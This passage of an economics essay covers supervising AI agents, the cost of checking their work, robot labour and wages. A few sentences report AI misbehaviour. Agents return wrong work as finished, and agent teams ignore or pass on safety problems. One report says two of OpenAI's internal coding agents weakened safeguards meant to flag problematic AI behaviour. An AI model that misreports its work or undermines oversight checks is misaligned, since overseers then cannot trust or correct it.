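In practice the operator reaches the limit earlier, because agents finish at irregular times. Suppose ten agents each run for an hour on average, then stop until the operator has spent an average of six minutes with them. If both times are exponentially distributed, which is a rough but reasonable assumption, the standard queueing model for a mechanic who looks after ten machines applies. On average, about 7.9 agents are running at any moment, and the other 2.1 are getting help or waiting for it. With twenty agents, about ten are running and ten are stopped. The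 operator can clear the queue by checking less carefully, and busy people probably sometimes do.

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, describes the other limit. If a share $s$ of a project can be split among $n$ agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, the project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/n}$$

When 90% of the work can be split among agents, ten agents make the project about 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it about 9.2 times as fast. The speed-up stays below 10 however many agents are added, because the remaining tenth of the work takes as long as before. Raising the share that can be split, $s$, to 99% would help far more than adding agents, since a hundred agents would then give a speed-up of about 50.

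The law applies to a single project with a deadline. A firm with a hundred unrelated contracts to review loses nothing by giving one to each of a hundred agents. Many steps in scientific work, such as growing cells or waiting for a reaction to finish, can't be split up so easily. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

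### Experiments with teams of agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested both limits in practice in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions a processor can run. Carlini set sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write one from scratch, with no manager among them. Each copy wrote a small file to mark a task as taken, did the work, merged it into the common code and picked another task. Over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, the copies wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The resulting compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

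Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. In terms of Amdahl's law, $s$ had fallen sharply. Carlini restored it by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. Each agent then had different files to debug.

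The tests also saved a great deal of review time. Someone who could review 200 lines an hour would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read all that code. But compilers are unusually easy to check. They have large public test suites, and Carlini could use a trusted compiler to supply the right answers. Few employers have equivalents for the work they want done. The finished compiler still had serious flaws. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, the programs it compiled ran slowly, and late in the project new features often broke old ones.

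Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure to compare teams of AI agents with single agents. They kept the tools and token budgets the same so that a team couldn't do better just by using more tokens. On financial analysis, where agents could investigate different questions separately, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task whose steps depended on one another, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. The agents used part of their fixed token budget to communicate with each other, which left less for the problem.

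How the agents were organised also affected how mistakes spread. Agents that worked independently and never compared results amplified errors 17.2-fold by the researchers' measure, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. Using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent could solve roughly 45% of a task's problems. That threshold came from 2025 models and particular benchmarks, so it may have moved, but it suggests that a better model can sometimes replace a team.

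In November 2026, *Aligning AI Teams* by Srinivasan and colleagues reported that teams of AI agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also see when human bystanders each expect somebody else to call for help. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably fix this, but naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having the coordinator publish a safety specification for the others to follow.

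### Layers of management

Human organisations face the same shortage of attention and deal with it by adding managers. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why this works. Workers learn to handle common problems and pass unusual ones upwards, so experts spend their time only on questions that need an expert.

In a simple version, each worker meets one problem an hour and solves a share $q$ of them. A manager spends $h$ hours on each of the rest. The manager can then serve

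$$n = \frac{1}{h\,(1-q)}$$

workers. If the workers solve 80% of their problems and each of the others takes half an hour, $n$ is ten. The attention per agent-hour, $r$, is the same as $h(1-q)$, so an operator can raise the number of agents either by making them more capable or by answering their questions faster.

A middle layer of coordinating agents would again multiply the number of agents one person can direct. A hundred working agents with those success rates would raise 20 questions an hour, enough to keep ten coordinators busy. If the coordinators could answer 90% of them, the other two would reach the human operator and take up the whole hour. One person would then direct a hundred working agents instead of ten, and a second layer as good as the first would raise that to a thousand. Coordinating agents that start subagents already do a primitive version of this.

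Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model such a hierarchy with AI in it in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). People's work in the model depends on how the AI's knowledge compares with theirs. A basic AI that can work on its own takes over routine work and pushes people towards solving exceptional problems. A more advanced AI serves as the expert whom others consult, and more people move into routine work. OpenAI's research organisation in 2026 looks like the first case, with people setting the direction and stepping in when agents get stuck, while its shrinking help desks look a little like the second.

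The arithmetic of layers depends on workers knowing when they are stuck. A junior lawyer who can't answer a question usually realises it and asks for help. AI agents often don't, which is why Owen and Bye subtitled their article "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Suppose an agent can't do 20 out of 100 jobs correctly, but asks for help with only ten of them. It returns the other 90 as finished, including ten that are wrong. A manager who waits for questions will miss those ten errors, and finding them requires checking all 90 jobs.

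### When checking becomes the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this kind of checking will limit the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a piece of work with the cost of verifying it. The first falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the second falls slowly, if at all, because verification depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, agents can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Their output is valuable only to the extent that people can tell good work from work that merely looks good.

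OpenAI's GDPval tasks take 404 minutes to do by hand and 109 minutes to check, so someone who only checked agents' work could check 3.7 tasks in the time it takes to do one, however many agents were running. At GPT-5's success rate of 39%, about 1.4 of those 3.7 would be good enough. At a success rate of 90%, about 3.3 would be, so even excellent agents would only slightly more than triple a professional's output if a person had to inspect everything with the same care.

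Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" arrangement, in which people state what they want, machines carry it out, and people check the result and take responsibility for it. They doubt it would be stable. Experts learn by doing routine work as juniors, so a firm that gives routine work to agents trains fewer future checkers. Senior staff also help to replace themselves when they write down what they know for machines to learn. Competition pushes firms to skip checks, since a firm that deploys unchecked agents keeps the savings while other people bear part of the damage.

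The argument is theoretical, and its weakest part is the claim that verification is tied to human biology. Verification is much harder for some kinds of work than for others, and people can invest in making it easier. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without getting tired, and Carlini's borrowed compiler made thousands of bugs easy to find. A company can also inspect a random sample of its agents' output, as factories do, and accept a known rate of error. Sampling works well for a million insurance letters but badly for a bridge, where even one unchecked mistake is unacceptable. Catalini and colleagues note that AI first spread in uses where people could check an answer in seconds, such as chat, images and short code. Their theory is most persuasive for long assignments whose faults take years to appear.

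Scientists already feel some of this pressure. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck in science and raises the question of how peer review will cope with a flood of AI-generated ideas. OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October was a small early example. The Rundown AI reports that one day after publishing them, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, which spare readers most of the checking, but mathematicians have to find errors in the rest by reading them.

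AI can be used to check the work of other AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence when the checker has the same blind spots as the worker. The severity of this problem depends on how often the two make identical errors. A checker can still be useful without being independent, since the critic agent in the Center for AI Safety's freelance tests improved the final work.

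### Firms without human managers

If AI could also do the checking, a firm might need no human middle managers. Dwarkesh Patel describes such a company in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He asks what Google could do with a million AI engineers who had all the judgment and unwritten knowledge of its best people. Google could also copy its management. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could take part in decisions throughout the company that the real Pichai never has time to hear about, then combine what they learned.

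This would remove several problems that large firms usually have. They lose information at every level of reporting, and struggle to hire people as good as their founders or to pass on a culture that works. Copies of one capable manager would start with the same knowledge and aims, so head office could grow with the business instead of becoming its bottleneck. In Garicano's terms, the firm could add expert attention whenever it had spare chips.

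No such firm exists, and it would depend on abilities that agents had only partly by late 2026. The copies would need to learn on the job and pool what they learned, but current agents do both poorly. They would also need the kind of judgment that OpenAI's researchers still find lacking. Even a firm with perfect AI managers would have to wait for customers, courts and experiments, so Amdahl's law would still limit the speed of much of its work.

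A human owner of the firm would also know very little about what most of its agents were doing. An owner who spent eight hours a day supervising a million agents would have about three hundredths of a second to check each agent's daily work. The owner would learn about everything else through other AI systems or not at all. OpenAI has had a small version of this problem. According to EconoTimes, the company disclosed in an October incident report that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

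## Robots and the automation of physical work

The AI agents described so far can act only through computers. A company that handed all its office work to them would still need people to unload lorries, connect cables and mend machines. A general-purpose robot would take an instruction in ordinary language and work out the movements itself, unlike the single-purpose robots already common in factories. An operator could therefore switch a fleet from packing boxes to sorting car parts by changing the instruction.

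### How a robot learns a job

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest robot software as a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements of the arms and hands. Such a model usually starts as one trained on text and pictures, which can recognise a cup but has not been trained to grip one. *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026) points out that the internet has vastly more text than recordings of hands gripping screws. Robot developers therefore have to produce much of their own data.

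The most direct method is for a person to operate the robot by remote control. Software records the camera images and the robot's movements, and a model learns to predict the movements from the images. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that the company Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of task-specific data for most of the household tasks in one set of challenges. This was enough because the model had already learned from a larger and more varied dataset. The Toyota Research Institute tested this kind of broad training in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Models with broad training matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task.

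A remote operator produces only an hour of data per hour of work, while a computer can simulate thousands of attempts at once. Abel reports that Google DeepMind used its reasoning model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated trials and digital copies of the workplaces. Simulation works better for moving around than for handling objects, because a robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room but can't pick up a glass.

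Robots can also learn by practice, through reinforcement learning. This is slow in the real world, partly because a person has to put objects back when the robot drops them.

A developer can train one model on data from a whole fleet of robots and install the new parameters on all of them. If a hundred robots each encounter one awkward parcel a day, every robot can learn from all hundred, though any fault in the update would also reach every robot. Robots with different bodies can also learn from each other's data. Google DeepMind (2025) described a model that learns across several kinds of robot, and according to The Robot Report, the company says a version of Gemini Robotics 2 adapts to an unfamiliar body with a few hours of data.

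Physical Intelligence has some of the best evidence that pooling data works. It trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and the model then tidied bedrooms in new homes almost as well as a model trained on data from those homes, though it often needed more than one try.

### What robots could do by late 2026

Google DeepMind, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, took jumbled metal parts from bins and put them into trays in the order the cars on the line needed them. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

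Abel notes that a human worker does this task with practically no errors. If the 96% applies to each part, a tray of ten parts would be entirely correct only 66% of the time. The companies called the test a proof of concept and, according to 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, did not disclose how many trials it included, how long it lasted or how fast the line was moving. If 96 of 100 trials had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%.

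Google DeepMind also tried the model on more than 200 other tasks. 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the largest gains over the earlier model. Scores rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. But gmagazine reports that Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task with a five-fingered hand, so the 0% presumably comes from a different robot or set-up. With the same hand, that model screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time. Robots with simple grippers reached 89.6% on precise insertion.

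General-purpose language models can also control robots. In Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot.

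The robots that do paid work have narrower jobs. The figures below come from Rivière and Denain's February 2026 survey, except those for the Mercedes-Benz test.

| Robot and task | Success | Speed compared with a person | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloading boxes | Over 99% | Apparently faster | Commercial warehouses |
| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and stowing goods | Over 99% | Close to human | Amazon's warehouses |
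| DYNA Robotics, folding towels and napkins | 99% | About 60% | Commercial laundry |
| CATL's humanoids, plugging connectors into batteries | 99%, by CATL's account | Human, by CATL's account | Battery production |
| Figure's humanoid, sorting packages | 95% | About a quarter | One-hour demonstration |
| Apollo 2, sorting car parts | 96% | Unpublished | Proof of concept |
| Physical Intelligence, keys and other household challenges | 52% on average | About a fifth (with a key) | Demonstrations |

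The most reliable robots work in places their owners can arrange to suit them. Stretch and Vulcan aren't humanoids, and Vulcan works in an area without people. Robots do much worse when the objects or surroundings change. In February, none had come close to assembling flat-pack furniture. In the nearest attempt, at Berkeley, a robot positioned identical planks while a person put in the screws.

Progress has nevertheless surprised some specialists. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges in September 2025, when he thought home robots were fifteen years away. Robots beat the test within months. But Physical Intelligence's 52% success rate comes from these challenges, so a robot that beat one could do the task, though not necessarily reliably.

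People still help most of these robots. A person steps in when Vulcan can't handle an item, and an employee has to bring Stretch to each container. Loki Robotics ran its cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but people had to control them remotely in many unusual situations. 1X showed its humanoid Neo watering plants, apparently with a person steering it. DYNA reported folding 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention, or about one every 100 seconds. If this is 60% of human speed, the person used for comparison took about a minute per napkin.

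### What a robot hour costs

Suppose a robot costs $P$ and lasts $L$ working hours. Each hour it needs $m$ of upkeep and $e$ of electricity, and a supervisor who earns $w$ an hour looks after $n$ robots. If the robot works at a fraction $s$ of human speed, the cost of doing what a person does in an hour is

$$c = \frac{P/L + m + e + w/n}{s}$$

A $30,000 robot that lasts 15,000 hours costs $2 an hour to buy. Adding $0.90 for upkeep, $0.10 for electricity and a tenth of a $30-an-hour supervisor's time brings the total to $6 an hour. If the robot works at half human speed, it costs $12 to do what a person does in an hour. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, put the pay of American labourers at $13 to $26 an hour, so this robot would be slightly cheaper than the lowest-paid of them.

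Real prices vary widely. According to Rivière and Denain, Unitree's G1 costs $13,500 and Figure's humanoid $130,000, while 1X offers Neo for $20,000 or $500 a month. At 300 hours of work a month, Neo's rent would be $1.67 an hour, close to the $2 in the example. Rivière and Denain also found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. The lifetime, upkeep, electricity and supervision figures are assumptions, because few robots of this kind have worked long enough to wear out. The table changes one input at a time, except that upkeep changes with the robot's price.

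| Change to the example | Per hour of running time | Per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| Price of $13,500 (Unitree's G1) | $4.40 | $8.80 |
| Price of $130,000 (Figure's humanoid) | $15.70 | $31.30 |
| 60% of human speed | $6.00 | $10.00 |
| A third of human speed | $6.00 | $18.00 |
| A tenth of human speed | $6.00 | $60.00 |
| One supervisor for 100 robots | $3.30 | $6.60 |
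| One remote operator for each robot | $33.00 | $66.00 |

Speed and supervision affect the cost of robot labour more than the purchase price does. Choosing Figure's robot over Unitree's adds about $22 per human-equivalent hour, even though it costs nearly ten times as much to buy. Slowing a robot from a third of human speed to a tenth adds $42. At a quarter of human speed, as in its package demonstration, Figure's robot would cost about $63 per human-equivalent hour, far more than a warehouse worker costs. A low purchase price also doesn't help if the robot can't do the job. When another company had Unitree's G1 water plants, it spilled water on the floor.

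The number of robots that one person can look after depends heavily on how often they fail. If a robot attempts 60 picks an hour and a person takes two minutes to fix each failure, a robot with a 96% success rate needs 4.8 minutes of help an hour, so one person can look after at most twelve. At 99% the limit is 50, and at 99.9% it is 500. As with AI agents, the practical numbers are lower because several robots may need help at once. A missing part on a car line can also hold up everyone further along, so the total working time lost would be much more than the supervisor's two minutes.

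In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. This assumes that the robot works at human speed, never stops to charge, and costs nothing to maintain or supervise. At half speed, the robot does $15 of work an hour and costs $4 an hour to run, so it needs about 2,700 hours to recover its price, or four and a half months at 20 hours a day. At a tenth of human speed, it does $3 of work an hour, which is less than it costs to run, so it never pays for itself.

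### Why robots multiply more slowly than software

An operator can start another copy of a model within moments if a chip is free, but building another robot takes metal, motors and a place on an assembly line. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers in September of that year. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

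Industrial robots are far more common. gmt8press' *China has the largest stock of industrial robots in the world* (2025) reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted 4.664 million in 2024, up 9% in a year, including 2.027 million in China. The federation expected companies to install another 575,000 in 2025 and more than 700,000 a year by 2028. Most industrial robots are single-purpose machines, so they add little to a workforce that an operator could redirect at will.

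Demand for humanoids could jump if they became much more capable, but factories would take time to meet it. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when funding is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car factory in the United States takes six to ten months.

The supply of parts also limits production, especially the supply of reducers, the gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs around six, so current output would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought every reducer. The number of reducers per robot could triple or more if other manufacturers copied the hands of Tesla's Optimus, which have about 50 actuators each. However, reducers are much easier to make than computer chips,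 and Chinese suppliers are already expanding.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Wartime production offers some support for growth this fast. During the Second World War, American fighter-plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

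Building ten million humanoid robots a year would require about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. If each robot worked 20 hours a day at half human speed, a year's production would do as much work as about 19 million people, which is well under 1% of the world's workforce.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people staff the factories. Davidson and Hadshar ask how fast production could grow if robots did that work, including making more robots. They expect AI to direct human manual workers first, using cameras and microphones to advise each one. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, better management would triple output, and former office staff would double the number of manual workers. The estimate is the product of three rough guesses, and it holds only if the extra workers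 have machines to use.

Robots would then replace the manual workers, and each generation of robots and factories would build a larger one. Davidson and Hadshar base one of their two estimates of the initial doubling time on American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

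Their other estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker. It would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because new factories are expensive and slow to build, then shorten it to about a year because AI would make the planning and design cheap. The main text gives that figure, while the appendix ends with "a few years".

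These estimates assume robots that are at least as good as people. A robot that worked day and night at a third of human speed would do only $40,000 of work a year and take two and a half years to pay for itself, not counting new factories. The manufacturing estimate also leaves out wear and the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories.

Binder's calculation includes those suppliers. It combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment each industry owns. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them. An economy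 that could make its own workers could reinvest far more. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

That growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right machines. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. This is faster than Denain and Rivière's projection, but Binder assumes that AI can already do all human work and that investors redirect much of the economy into robots.

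Davidson and Hadshar argue that growth would also speed up, because robots get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. From experience in other industries, they estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and the first doubling took a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months and the three after that nine months. Mathematically, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest physically possible doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But the industrial data measure how fast costs fall, not how fast factories can build things, and lower costs do little to shorten steps such as the hardening of concrete.

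Energy may limit growth to a slower pace. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong objected that a solar-powered factory might not be able to copy itself at the speed assumed in the essay. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, an economy that put all its solar power into making more panels would still need about eight months to double its supply. Better panels would shorten this, but to double the supply every week, they would have to generate that energy in about ten days.

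Raw materials look like a weaker objection. Binder notes that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Specific parts could still cause delays long before any mineral ran out, as the shortage of reducers shows.

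Binder also argues that if robots never learned one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because workers displaced from the other nineteen could move to that one. This works if most people can learn the remaining task quickly. If it were repairing chip-making machines, a million former warehouse workers wouldn't help much for several years.

The larger disagreement is over dexterity. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that existing hardware is good enough because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. This is persuasive evidence of what the hardware can do under skilled control, but it doesn't show that AI will soon provide that control, since current language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly.

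An industrial explosion needs construction, machining and assembly most. Autonomous robots have made little progress in construction, where sites change every day, or in assembly, which requires precision over many steps. Robots that could assemble another robot's gearbox from unfamiliar parts, at close to human speed, would be much better evidence for Davidson and Hadshar's argument than further gains in folding towels.

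## Effects on wages, jobs and ownership

If robots and AI agents could do nearly all skilled work, they would cap what people could earn from the same work. Suppose a translator finishes five pages an hour, and an AI service sells equally good translations for $2 a page, including checking. No client has a reason to pay the translator more than $2 a page, so she can earn at most $10 an hour, however long she trained. If the service cuts its price to 20 cents a page, she can earn at most $1 an hour.

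When a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker at a task, the wage for it can't stay above the price of the machine's work. But workers can move to tasks that machines do badly, and machine work can stay expensive while chips are scarce. Economists' disagreements about future wages are mostly about how much these two factors would protect workers, and for how long.

### Displacement and new tasks

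Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the usual framework in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They treat production as a range of tasks, and firms give each task to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose that work (the displacement effect). But production also gets cheaper, so people buy more and firms need more labour for the remaining tasks. Over time, firms also invent new tasks in which people have an advantage, such as programming after the arrival of computers.

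The average wage $w$ depends on labour's share of income, $s_L$, total output, $Y$, and the number of workers, $L$:

$$w = \frac{s_L\,Y}{L}$$

Suppose automation cuts labour's share of output from 60% to 50% and raises output by 10%, from 100 to 110. Total wages fall from 60 to 55, or about 8%. Output would have to rise by 20% for workers to break even. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace are therefore the worst kind for workers, because they displace labour without adding much output.

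New tasks have helped workers recover from earlier waves of automation, but Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that they always will. They argue that a new job mostly recombines small mental operations that people already performed. Writing prompts for an AI was a new occupation, for example, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging it. If machines can do each operation in a new job, they can do the job as soon as it exists.

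### What happens to wages near full automation

Korinek and Suh rank these small tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs for each. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain complexity and none above it. Output is

$$Y = A\left[\int y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,d\Phi(i)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $A$ is the general level of productivity, $y(i)$ is the amount done of tasks with complexity $i$, $\Phi$ describes how many tasks there are at each level of complexity, and $\sigma$ is how easily one task can stand in for another. Korinek and Suh set $\sigma$ below 1, so a surplus of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. People can do every task, and a unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker.

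With $K$ units of capital and $L$ workers, labour stays scarce while the automated share of tasks is below $K/(K+L)$. Above that share, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, so some have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. The table shows the results for $\sigma = 0.5$, with the wage before any automation set at 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 9 units of capital per worker | Wage with 99 units of capital per worker |
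|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 30.3 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With nine units of capital, wages rise until machines do about 70% of tasks and then fall. At 90% automation, workers earn thirty times as much with 99 units of capital as with nine, because so much machinery depends on the few tasks only they can do. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. At full automation, the wage drops to 1 however much capital there is.

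One set of simulations follows four paths. Under business as usual, the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each period, and wages rise indefinitely at about the pace rich countries have seen for a century. In two other scenarios, human tasks have a maximum complexity, and machines reach it in 20 years or in five, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Growth is about ten times faster than under business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last scenario, AI automates much mental work at once and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages also collapse, but they recover when capital catches up. Automation that comes too quickly can lower wages even if it never reaches every task, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out.

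The result depends heavily on the hardest tasks, and nobody has measured how hard they are for machines. Korinek and Suh argue that this difficulty has an upper limit because the brain has finite computing power. That seems right about what is technically possible, but it gives no basis for predicting when machines will reach the limit or at what price.

They also find that averages can hide wide differences between workers. When some people are easier for machines to replace than others, a shrinking group can earn more and more while most people's skills lose value. In the AGI scenarios, slowing automation would bring workers significant gains, but the economy would forgo a growing fraction of output.

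### An economy where computing sets the wage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the economy's long-run state after the transition. The model assumes that some finite amount of computing can replicate any valuable work, including physical work and therapy, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, must expand for growth to continue indefinitely. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

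Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could never keep up with a growing economy. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

where $Q$ is the supply of computing, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the computing needed to replicate one of them at the most demanding task that skill covers. $A$ is now the output from one unit of computing. People and computers simply add together, as in Hanson's model. A worker is worth the computing she frees for other uses, so her wage is $A\,c_s$. People in supplementary work earn less than the cost of replicating them, since otherwise machines would have taken over their jobs too.

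Because $A$ and $c_s$ settle at fixed values, wages stop growing while output keeps rising with $Q$, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. The world's AI chips, equivalent to 15 million H100s in January 2026, performed about 1.5 × 10²². Their total computing power would have to grow roughly 5,000-fold to 500,000-fold to match all human brains, at which point labour would still receive about half of all income. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, that would take 9 to 14 years. The growth rate may not last, and AI could need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

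The transition to that point could be gradual or abrupt. If AI methods already work but chips are scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worth using chips for it, and workers move to other tasks gradually. If chips are plentiful but the methods don't yet work, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers who still have one task that machines can't do may earn a large premium for it, then suddenly lose it when a breakthrough automates that task.

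### Whether comparative advantage protects pay

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics writer Noah Smith, is the best-known argument for optimism. It rests on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from her legal work. Smith argues that computing power will be limited, as the lawyer's time is, and that if it is more valuable in other uses, people will keep well-paid work that AI could do better.

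Matthew Barnett took the opposite view in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an article for Epoch AI. He argued that comparative advantage implies people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. AGI would add an enormous amount of labour to an economy with a fixed supply of land and other natural resources, so each extra worker, human or machine, would add less output than the one before.

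A small example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose that in an hour a chip can either do drug research or review four contracts, while a person can review one contract and can't do drug research. A person's food and housing cost $4 a day, of which $3 is land rent. Building and running a chip costs $4 an hour, of which 10 cents is land rent.

| Assumption | Value of a chip-hour | Most a person can charge per contract | Pay for eight hours | A day's food and housing |
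|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of chips; research worth $400 an hour | $400 | $100 | $800 | $4 |
| Anyone can add chips at cost | $4 | $1 | $8 | $4 |
| Anyone can add chips at cost; land rent rises tenfold | $4.90 | $1.23 | $9.80 | $31 |

In the first row, Smith's argument holds. Using a chip for contracts means giving up $400 of research, so a person can charge up to $100 for a contract. In the second row, companies keep adding chips until another hour of research is worth only $4. The person still has a comparative advantage in contracts, but it earns her $1 an hour. She can live on that because machines have also made food and housing cheap. In the last row, her wage rises slightly but covers less than a third of her living costs, because people need far more land than chips do.

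High pay therefore depends on chips staying scarce, and people can live on their wages only if they don't have to outbid machines for land or energy. Scarcity could last for years, since demand for AI work has recently grown faster than supply. But high prices give companies a strong reason to build more chips, so scarcity is a weak basis for optimism about the long run. Barnett's outcome also looks distant, because machines use very little of the world's land and solar panels can be built in deserts where crops don't grow. Smith accepts that competition for energy could impoverish people, and suggests that governments could reserve some energy for human use.

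Restrepo's model supports part of each argument. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading it as a formal version of the view that AI's opportunity costs keep human work worth paying for. Restrepo shows that if labour and computing were the only scarce resources, total wages wouldn't fall below their pre-AGI level. People could always produce what they had before in a zone without AI, so in a competitive economy they would join the AI economy only if it paid at least as well.

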